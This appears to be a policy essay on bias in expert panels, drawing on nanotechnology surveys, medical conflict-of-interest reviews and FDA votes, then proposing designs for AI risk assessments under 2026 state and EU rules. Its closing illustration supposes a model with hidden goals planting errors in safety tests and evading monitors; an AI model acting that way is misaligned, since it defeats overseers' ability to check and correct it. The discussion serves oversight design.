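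Johansson, an anthropologist, later spent a year in Swedish laboratories and another in Californian ones, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists for *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017). The nanoscientists, mainly electrical and physical engineers, played down the risks and spoke of their materials with affection, while the toxicologists stressed how unpredictable the materials were. Both groups followed much the same safety rules in the laboratory, so the difference in outlook did not come from carelessness there.

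*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey with a larger sample than these studies had. The researchers emailed 2,100 experts in the United States and Canada and analysed 404 responses.

| | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 180 | 121 | 103 |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| Benefits will greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
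| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

The experts also rated the risk in 14 situations, such as workplace exposure and the use of nanomaterials in cosmetics. Developers saw the least risk and regulators the most, but the groups largely agreed on which situations were riskier. The survey's main weakness is the low response rate among developers, since those who replied may not be typical.

The differences were small compared with the disagreement within each group. Group membership explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for gender, training and employer. Beaudrie and colleagues concluded that attitudes, such as a preference for precaution, mattered more than group membership. But 85 per cent of the developers had trained only in the physical sciences, and 97 per cent of the regulators worked for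 government, so adjusting for training and employer removes much of what makes someone a developer or a regulator. People may also come to prefer precaution because they work as regulators.

Even 4 per cent can matter to a panel. The regulators' average on the overall risk scale was a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ) above the developers'. If individual views follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen regulator would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65 times in 100. Averages vary less than individual views, so if a group of ten regulators and a group of ten developers each averaged their members' views, the regulators would be the more worried group about 88 times in 100. Real panels argue instead of averaging, and nobody picks their members at random, but the calculation shows how a weak tendency in individuals can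 become a fairly dependable one in groups.

However, all three groups, developers included, thought on average that the existing rules were inadequate, and preferred precaution to voluntary schemes. A panel of developers might therefore have rated the hazard lower than a panel of regulators and still have recommended new rules.

### When scientists worry more than the public

A comparison with the public gave a different result. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 leading nanotechnology scientists by post. Of seven possible drawbacks, the public worried more about five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists worried more about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

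The response rates were about 31 per cent for the public and 40 per cent for the scientists. A bigger problem is that few members of the public had a view to report. Bertoldo and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 studies in which more than half the participants said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. Many of those who did not mention pollution had probably never heard of the issue, whereas scientists had argued for years about the shortage of safety research.

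These findings are compatible because each study compared developers with a different group. On health and pollution, toxicologists were more worried than developers, and developers were more worried than the public. On privacy and jobs, the public was more worried than the scientists. No single survey covered all these groups, so these rankings are pieced together from separate studies. If they are right, replacing a chemist with a toxicologist would make a panel more concerned about lung damage, but replacing the chemist with a randomly chosen citizen might make it less concerned. Similarly, AI specialists were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were.

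Surveys can also help separate the effect of scientists' training from that of their jobs. Bertoldo and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 758 people with a professional interest in nanotechnology and received 163 replies. Researchers, administrators, regulators and policy officials did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw. Physicists and chemists, however, saw less risk than toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists, although all of them saw much the same opportunities. This is weak evidence that training explains the differences better than material interest does. The survey grouped researchers who developed materials with those who tested them. Most of the people contacted also came from the mailing list of a European network on nanotechnology safety, which probably included few physicists with no interest in hazards.

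There is some evidence from other fields that experts' risk ratings also vary with their employer. Johansson and Boholm describe a study in which university scientists rated the risks of nuclear energy and nuclear waste higher than did experts who worked more closely with the nuclear industry. Being paid by an employer may give experts a reason to see less risk, or the employer may attract people who already saw less.

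### Doctors judging their own procedures

Scientists may express views in a survey that they would not sign their names to as members of a panel. Medicine has thousands of panels, and researchers can count how often those panels favour a treatment.

Specialists tend to favour the treatments they know best. Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998) rated the research evidence for this as clear in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a British review of 177 articles. Only limited evidence was available on how to mix panel members, and it suggested that similar people are best for finding common ground and varied people for exploring uncertainty. The reviewers also found that panelists' views tend to converge when they vote repeatedly, but it was unclear whether the agreed answer is any more accurate.

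*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 comparisons of people within a group and 30 comparisons between groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who did not. People whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. This second result is closer to the situation of scientists asked whether their own laboratories need stricter rules. Hutchings and Raine preferred panels from several specialties because such panels can take account of more opinions. Apart from specialty, they found little general evidence about which characteristics of members or groups matter.

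None of this shows that the specialists were wrong. A surgeon who has performed an operation 500 times may overrate it out of habit or self-interest, or may know better than a physician which patients it helps.

### What a risk ratio of 1.26 means

The largest body of evidence concerns financial ties. In 2020 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published a review of 21 studies of financial and other conflicts of interest. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) also reported the review in a medical journal, as *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*. They compared how often documents favoured the product when their authors or members had ties to drug or device companies and when they had none.

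They expressed the result as a risk ratio, which is the rate of favourable verdicts among conflicted documents divided by the rate among the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that conflicted documents gave favourable verdicts twice as often. The 95 per cent interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

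| Type of document | Number | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Suppose panels without conflicts favour a treatment 40 per cent of the time. With a ratio of 1.26, conflicted panels would favour it 50.4 per cent of the time (0.40 × 1.26), with an interval of about 44 to 58 per cent. Even if the conflicts caused the whole difference, about four in five of the conflicted panels' favourable verdicts would have been favourable anyway. A reader of one favourable report from a conflicted panel therefore has a reason for caution but little reason to assume that the conflict produced the verdict.

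A handful of histories like those of Asilomar and Ascot could not show that insider panels on new technologies reassure people 1.26 times as often as other panels do, even if they do. If 50 per cent of insider panels and 40 per cent of other panels reached favourable verdicts, six panels of each kind would produce, on average, 3.0 and 2.4 favourable verdicts. A researcher would need about 350 panels of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference.

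Two papers interpret the table differently. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines, opinion pieces and reviews by authors without financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites only the result for guidelines, whose interval includes 1, and calls the influence of conflicts uncertain. The Cochrane reviewers had not planned to combine the four types of document, and decisions made after seeing the data deserve some suspicion. But three of the four separate ratios are nearly the same, which makes combining them more reasonable.

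The more serious weakness is that the documents being compared often dealt with different drugs. If most heart specialists have company ties and most new heart drugs work well, while fewer psychiatrists have ties and fewer new psychiatric drugs work, conflicted committees would approve more drugs even if every member voted honestly. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 studies had not dealt adequately with this problem, and rated only one study adequate overall. Eleven studies also relied entirely on what authors had disclosed, so some conflicted documents must have been counted as unconflicted, which probably makes the ratio too low.

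### Radiologists and breast screening

A radiologist with no financial ties to a company may still depend on X-ray screening for work and professional standing, much as an insider on a technology panel depends on the technology. The Cochrane team found only one study of this kind of stake. It covered 12 guidelines on breast screening, and those with a radiologist among the authors recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as the rest. The confidence interval, 0.92 to 4.77, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

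The published ratio and interval match a split in which all five guidelines with a radiologist recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without. (Statisticians usually add half a case to each cell when one cell is zero, which changes the ratio from 2.33 to 2.10.) This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the 12 guidelines recommended screening overall. If radiologists had been assigned to five of the 12 at random, all five would have recommended it about 7 per cent of the time.

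With so few guidelines, each one has a large effect on the result. If one of the five had advised against routine screening, the ratio would have dropped to 1.87, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.9. Intervals narrow only with the square root of the sample size, so even 48 guidelines with the same ratio would have given an interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.2. The study is therefore compatible with radiologists making no difference to the rate of such recommendations or more than quadrupling it.

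*Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (Raichand, Dunn and colleagues, 2017) examined a larger sample of 50 evidence reviews, published from 2000 to 2015, which contained 59 conclusions. Clinicians reached favourable conclusions in 12 of 19 cases (63 per cent), and other authors, mainly specialists in public health and statistics, in 13 of 40 (32 per cent). The clinicians' rate was 1.94 times as high, with a rough interval from 1.1 to 3.4. All the teams studied the same procedure, so this comparison is closer to a set of matched pairs than most of the Cochrane data are.

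The reviews still differed in the patients and the studies they covered, and Raichand and colleagues classified mixed teams by the corresponding author alone. Only four of the clinicians were radiologists, so most of the others did not earn a living from mammograms. Perhaps training and familiarity, rather than income, lead doctors who treat cancer to imagine a missed tumour more easily than an unnecessary operation. Six of the eight conclusions by authors who declared a financial interest were favourable, compared with 10 of 32 by authors who declared none, so money may also have played a part.

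Professional loyalty and financial interests are often hard to separate. In *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which cardiologists and heart surgeons compared stents with bypass surgery. After five years, the main outcome, which combined deaths, strokes and heart attacks, showed no difference, but more of the stent patients had died. The chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned because the draft paper played down the deaths, and the European surgeons' association later withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists. Each profession favoured its own procedure, but the stent maker had also paid for the trial. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues conclude that evidence on the effect of non-financial interests remains limited and rarely replicated.

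### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and records their votes and financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. The results are odds ratios, which look larger than risk ratios when the outcome is common. The table therefore converts them, assuming that members with no ties vote for the company 40 per cent of the time.

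| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% (assumed) |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 44% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 50% |
| On an advisory board, only for the company | 4.97 | 77% |

Panel members who worked for several companies showed no clear bias. This pattern suggests that loyalty to one company matters more than being paid by the industry. It doesn't prove that the payments changed anyone's mind, because a company may invite experts who already like its drug onto its advisory board.

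Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied the same kind of committee and found much less cause for concern. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did. When an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and the remaining members voted for approval more often, the opposite of what reformers had intended. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties to industry may go together with expertise, so excluding people with ties can also reduce a committee's expertise.

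*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a newer review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, helps explain why these studies disagree. It found 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022, with mixed results on members' votes but much more consistent results on members of the public who spoke at the meetings. A quarter of these speakers disclosed financial conflicts, and their odds of praising the product were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. Osterholm's 2012 complaint about the bird flu board also concerned the choice of speakers. Rules that cover only voting members may miss the people with the strongest interests.

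Outsiders on these committees can have ties as well. The agency appoints patient and consumer representatives to speak for the public. But Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that some are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. The agency has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists.

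### From treatments to hazards

The medical figures might be too high or too low for a panel on a new technology. A doctor who recommends a drug weighs a benefit against a harm for patients who are already ill, while a panel on a new technology often has to say whether a danger exists at all, sometimes before anyone has been exposed to it.

Drug committees usually have clinical trials, which limit how much a member's bias can affect their judgment. Hazard panels often have to rely on analogy and a few animal studies. In the Cochrane review, the ratio was highest for opinion pieces, which leave authors the most room for interpretation. If bias has more effect when evidence is thin, the ratio for hazard panels could be well above 1.26. This is only a plausible guess, though, because the interval for opinion pieces is very wide.

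It is also harder to predict which judgment would benefit an insider. A consultant to a drug company nearly always gains from approval, but some insiders, such as solar geoengineering researchers, can gain from alarm. Averaging insiders with opposite interests could produce a ratio near 1 even if all of them followed self-interest.

The closest medical parallel to denying a danger comes from breast screening. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused trouble, so some women have surgery they did not need. Raichand and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which authors who worked in screening were more likely than others to play down or reject this harm. Working in screening gave those authors both a stake in the answer and close knowledge of the procedure, as insiders on a technology panel usually have.

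Financial ties are a poor model for professional identity in one important respect. Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members with ties to competing companies, perhaps because their interests offset each other. That may not happen when a panel judges a whole technology. A ban on gene splicing, for example, would have hurt every laboratory that used it, including rivals. Insiders on such a panel are more like radiologists judging screening than consultants judging one company's drug, and there is much less evidence about professional identity than about money.

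Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference in effect between documents where most authors had financial conflicts and those where only a minority did. If the same is true of hazard panels, giving outsiders a majority would not be enough to remove the insiders' influence. But the comparison used little data, and none of the studies recorded whether the conflicted person had chaired the committee or only attended.

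Nejstgaard and colleagues would like future researchers to match documents on the same question. Two studies in their review had done this, but each compared only one guideline by authors with financial conflicts with one by authors without. One pair dealt with efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. In both pairs, only the guideline by authors with conflicts favoured the treatment.

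## Designing AI risk assessments that people outside the field can believe

Whoever sets up an AI risk assessment has to decide how many insiders to appoint, what question to ask, which speakers and documents to include, how members record their views, and who pays for the work. Each of these choices can change the verdict, and each safeguard has a drawback, usually delay, less secrecy or less expertise.

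### Choosing the members and the question

Companies and governments can both choose sympathetic reviewers. An open call for members makes that harder, but it can take longer than AI companies take to replace their leading models. The EU invited applications for its scientific panel on AI in June 2025 and announced the members a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

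Medicine provides the best evidence on whom to appoint to a panel. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, advised the World Health Organization on panels that write medical guidelines. They accepted that specialists favour the procedures they perform, but found much less evidence about which mix of members gives the best advice. Research on group size, mostly from psychology, suggests that reliability falls quickly when a panel has fewer than about six members and improves little with more than about 12.

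A panel's estimate can improve more from varied membership than from extra members. If 12 people make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average is typically 29 per cent of one person's (1/√12), and doubling the panel to 24 cuts it to 20 per cent. But people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance (the square of the typical error) in each member's estimate comes from errors they all share, the error in the average is 74 per cent of one person's with 12 members and 72 per cent with 24. Adding another dozen AI researchers would then barely improve the estimate, but adding a few people who make different mistakes would help.

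The sponsor has a good reason to set the question, because it needs an answer it can use. But the dispute over the bird flu board's agenda in March 2012 suggests that the choice of speakers can matter as much as the choice of members. A panel can protect itself if it is allowed to call its own witnesses and say publicly when it thinks the question is too narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the EU panel some of this freedom. Panel members can prepare warnings on their own initiative, and the chair may ask for a hearing if three members want one. However, a panel that chooses its own question may drift from hazards it understands into policy matters outside its expertise.

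### Access, written estimates and dissent

METR's visits to AI companies showed that outsiders with access can find things the developers had missed. Access also increases the risk of leaks, so companies and governments limit it. On the EU panel, the member who leads a task can ask for a company's private information if at least a third of the panel agrees. The Commission's AI Office may refuse, but if it agrees, only that member and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see the information. On a panel of 60, 57 members would have to trust what the other three told them about it.

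If panel members write down their estimates before they talk, they can't simply adopt the most senior person's view. Comparing their first and last estimates also shows who changed their mind. But people may defend a number because they have already given it, so first estimates should probably be anonymous. Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement, which is a reason to ask for a range and an explanation with each estimate.

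Panels that publish only a consensus hide how many members doubted it. The AI researchers' 2009 report did not mention that the head of its subgroup on control was worried, whereas readers could see from the bird flu board's 12-to-6 vote that the case was close. Frederick Anderson, an American lawyer who had served on National Academies panels for 30 years, argued, however, in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that dissents weaken a report and give interest groups a last chance to grandstand.

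Anderson is right that a dissent can be written for show, and journalists may quote the most frightening one and ignore the rest. A panel can reduce these problems by requiring each dissenter to identify the evidence or assumption in dispute. Having independent referees check the report also helps. Anderson praised the Academies for letting a separate committee decide whether a panel had properly answered its reviewers, and said this process had changed major conclusions.

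### Who pays and who can stop publication

An evaluator who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. One remedy is for a government to pay evaluators from a levy on AI companies, so that the companies would fund the work without choosing who did it. New York will collect a similar levy under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which charges large AI developers for the cost of running the law.

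Governments could also do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading AI companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It comments on an American proposal to require a federal testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a company could release one if the centre missed its deadline. A government could therefore weaken the rule without amending it by understaffing the centre.

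A government that wants its AI industry to succeed also has an interest in what a risk assessment concludes. Critics of the US nanotechnology strategy wanted one group to promote the technology and another to assess its risks. That is sensible for AI too, though a separate safety body may know less about what the promoters are planning and have less influence over them.

The reviewer's right to publish matters most when the findings are unfavorable. Companies have let METR into their offices partly because they could remove secrets from its reports, and they might refuse to admit a reviewer who could publish anything. If a law guaranteed access, they could not refuse. A company could still ask for a passage to be cut, but an official would decide whether to cut it, and the reviewer could tell readers whether the missing passage affected the conclusion.

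### The shared pool of experts

All these safeguards depend on having enough qualified people. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) describes a "shared pool" dilemma, in which the knowledge that makes a scientist useful to a regulator also makes that scientist attractive to the companies it regulates. If the regulator excludes everyone with industry ties, it may be left with people who know too little.

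A survey of advisers at 11 FDA committee meetings in 2003 received replies from 92 of the 139. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the process an average of 6.1 both for impartiality and for the fairness to the public of its rules on conflicts of interest. But in written comments, many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. One wrote that the agency "prefers ignorance to perceived conflicts". The respondents had mostly passed the conflict screening themselves and were judging committees they sat on, so the survey is better evidence of what bothers advisers than of whether the committees were impartial.

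Anderson went further, arguing that strict rules on balance and disclosure drive the best scientists away. Candidates for the EPA's board had to list their assets, clients and research projects, and the financial ties of their spouses and dependent children. Interest groups could then attack them in public, and anyone the board passed over might look tainted. He thought busy scientists would decline, and officials would settle for people whose main qualification was having no opinion. Anderson called his evidence "impressionistic" and had collected no data. He also followed the EPA's board as part of his law practice, so he was not a detached observer.

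Later evidence supports part of his argument, since average expertise on FDA committees fell after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest. But the most expert people are not always the best at weighing evidence. Fretheim and colleagues cite a study of review articles, which found that authors with more expertise had stronger prior opinions, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. A panel may need leading experts to find a technical flaw, but it can often judge the literature as a whole without them.

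Organisers can also enlarge the pool by recruiting from neighbouring fields. McComas and colleagues suggest defining expertise more broadly to include people without the usual credentials. The mirror-life case supports them, because immunologists and ecologists saw the danger rather than the cell builders. The European Commission filled all 60 seats on its AI panel, although members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This shows that qualified people without such ties exist, but many of them have never worked with an unreleased model.

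Another option is to let conflicted experts speak but not vote. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) did this with some specialists on its guideline groups, who were also not supposed to help with the final wording. The panel still benefits from their knowledge, though an eloquent specialist can sway the people who do vote. Some FDA advisers thought it unfair to the public when the person who knew most could not vote.

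Anderson agrees with McComas and colleagues that disclosing an interest is often better than disqualifying a panelist, but they disagree about who should be told. Anderson prefers a confidential discussion among the panelists, who can then question each other's arguments. That protects privacy, but it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the report. McComas and colleagues want public disclosure. Readers then learn about an interest but not whether it changed anything, so public disclosure works best when the panel also publishes reasons that readers can check.

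### Laws and proposals in late 2026

Three US states have laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws, which define catastrophic risk in much the same way, as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

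| Arrangement | Who chooses the outside reviewers | What they judge | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company, if it uses any | Whatever the company asks | The company's safety framework and reports on its models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company, if it uses any | Whatever the company asks | Much the same as in California |
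| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | The company, which must hire an auditor every year | Whether the company obeyed the law's safety requirements | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| EU scientific panel, appointed June 2026 | The European Commission | Risks, tests and classification of general-purpose models | Opinions, except for confidential parts |
| Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 | A rating and assignment system | The company's tests and risk reports | The evaluator's review |

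California and New York rely on what companies say about themselves. Both states require large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither requires them to hire any. Earlier drafts of the New York bill included a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law requires companies to send a state office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the public will not see them.

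Illinois has gone furthest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. But the company may require auditors to read material on its premises or forbid them to take notes. It also decides what to redact from the published report, although it must explain the redactions. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text.

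The main weakness is that the auditor checks compliance and does not have to judge how dangerous the models are. A company that set itself easy rules and followed them could pass. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might have to check whether a company's reassurances are accurate. But the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

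Another part of the Act may reveal more about disagreement inside a company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send directors quarterly summaries of those concerns. An employee who thinks a risk report is too optimistic could at least say so anonymously.

Companies may struggle to find auditors by 2028. Latham & Watkins warns that accounting firms may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or may not be independent enough of the companies. This is another example of the shared-pool dilemma. If a law lets companies choose from a tiny pool, they may be choosing between an auditor who doesn't understand AI safety and one who is too close to them.

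The EU panel is better protected from companies. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes 60 experts who serve for two years and whose subjects include engineering, auditing and AI's effects on society. They publish their interests, and the Commission pays those it appoints to particular tasks. But a university researcher whose career depends on AI counts as independent under these rules, so the panel could still contain many insiders. The panel also needs a majority to issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, so 30 alarmed members out of 60 would be one vote short. The list of documents the secretariat must publish does not include minority opinions.

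OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and that it reviews a model before staff use it and before release. A good safety case shows outside reviewers exactly which claims to challenge, but if only the company examines it, the review is still insider-only.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require every frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the most lenient reviewer. Unlike the Illinois audit, this review would directly assess whether the company's account of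 the danger is right.

That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw than Anthropic's voluntary offer. Rotating evaluators between companies might keep them from growing too close to the staff, though they would lose some of what they had learned with each move.

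### An illustration: could a model sabotage safety research?

Suppose a company wants a new model to write most of the code for its safety experiments. If the model had hidden goals, it could plant small errors in the tests that its successor has to pass. The company might then release a dangerous successor, believing it was safe. New York will require large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, starting in January 2027. Illinois will require the same from January 2028.

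In this invented example, the panel has to judge only how likely Model X is to do serious damage to the safety research before anyone notices, if the company uses it this way for six months with its current safeguards. A public agency with no role in promoting AI appoints 12 members after an open call, and a levy on AI companies funds their pay.

| Seats | Member | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
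| 2 | University researchers who train large models | Know how training can go wrong |
| 1 | Specialist in models' internal activity | Can judge claims about hidden goals |
| 1 | Professional tester of AI models | Knows how models behave when they detect a test |
| 2 | Computer security specialists | Know how employees sabotage their employers |
| 1 | Investigator of research fraud | Knows how people fake results |
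| 1 | Engineer who reviews aircraft safety cases | Can find gaps in a safety argument |
| 1 | Statistician | Can say what the tests are able to detect |
| 1 | Sociologist who studies industrial accidents | Knows why staff ignore warnings |
| 1 | Retired judge, as chair | Can run a fair hearing |
| 1 | Member of the public | Can ask whether the reasons make sense to a stranger |

The panel is mixed, with four insiders (the two researchers, the specialist in internal activity and the tester) and eight outsiders. None of the 12 has a current tie to the company or its rivals. The people who trained Model X give evidence and answer questions, but they don't vote or help write the report.

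The work takes ten weeks:

1. The agency publishes the question, the members' names and their interests. It invites comments only on the people it intends to appoint, as Anderson recommended, so that rejected candidates don't suffer in public.
2. The company hands over its full internal risk report and the records of its monitoring. Members without a technical background get some training.
3. In week three, before any discussion, each member writes down a probability, a range and the main reasons.
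4. The panel holds hearings and runs tests for four weeks. Any four members can call a witness or request a document.
5. Each member writes a second estimate alone. An insider and an outsider then draft the report together.
6. Independent referees decide whether the draft answers their criticisms. The company can ask for redactions, and the agency decides on them.

In the most important test, security specialists secretly plant 60 errors in the company's safety code and count how many its monitors catch. The statistician keeps the panel from reading too much into the result. Even if the monitors caught all 60, they might miss up to about 5 per cent of such errors (roughly 3/60, the usual upper limit when a test finds no failures). A clever model might also plant errors that are harder to find than those the specialists planted.

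Suppose instead that the monitors miss nine of the 60. The report could then show the members' estimates like this:

| | Before discussion | After hearings and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' median | 0.5% | 2% |
| Outsiders' median | 5% | 3% |
| Lowest and highest estimates | 0.1% to 20% | 0.5% to 15% |

Here the insiders become more worried because the monitors missed more than they expected, while the outsiders become less worried after learning how little of the company's system Model X can reach. Ten members sign the main report. The fraud investigator puts the risk at 15 per cent, and one of the researchers who train models puts it at 10 per cent. These two sign a short statement explaining that they expect a model to hide its errors better than people do. A reader who saw only "about 3 per cent" would miss their reason, which is the most useful part of the disagreement.

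The panel publishes its reasons, both sets of estimates, the minority statement, and a list of the documents the company refused to provide. It reports the size of the hazard, its confidence, and its advice separately. For example, it might call the risk modest and its confidence low, and advise that people rewrite the most important tests without the model's help. Ten weeks is a long time in AI, but it would fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests companies might wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

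Some of these choices have better support than others:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of expert | Good evidence from medicine that specialists favour their own methods |
| About 12 members | Research on groups, mostly outside risk assessment |
| Panel chooses its own speakers | Some evidence from FDA hearings, plus the bird flu dispute |
| Full access to company records | A few cases in which outsiders' questions exposed mistakes |
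| Four insiders out of 12 | Judgment; no study identifies the best share |
| A member of the public | Judgment; Fretheim and colleagues found almost no comparative evidence on how best to involve consumers |
| Estimates before discussion | Judgment, based on how people influence one another |
| Minority statements | Judgment, which Anderson would dispute |
| Appointment by an agency that doesn't promote AI | Judgment, based on cases in which sponsors chose sympathetic members |

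A government could replace some of this judgment with evidence by appointing two panels for the same model. Both would get the same question, documents and witnesses, but one would have four insiders and the other eight. A single pair would prove little, but if five companies each released two important models a year, there would be ten pairs a year. A small difference would show up sooner if the panels gave numerical estimates than if they only gave reassuring or alarming verdicts.
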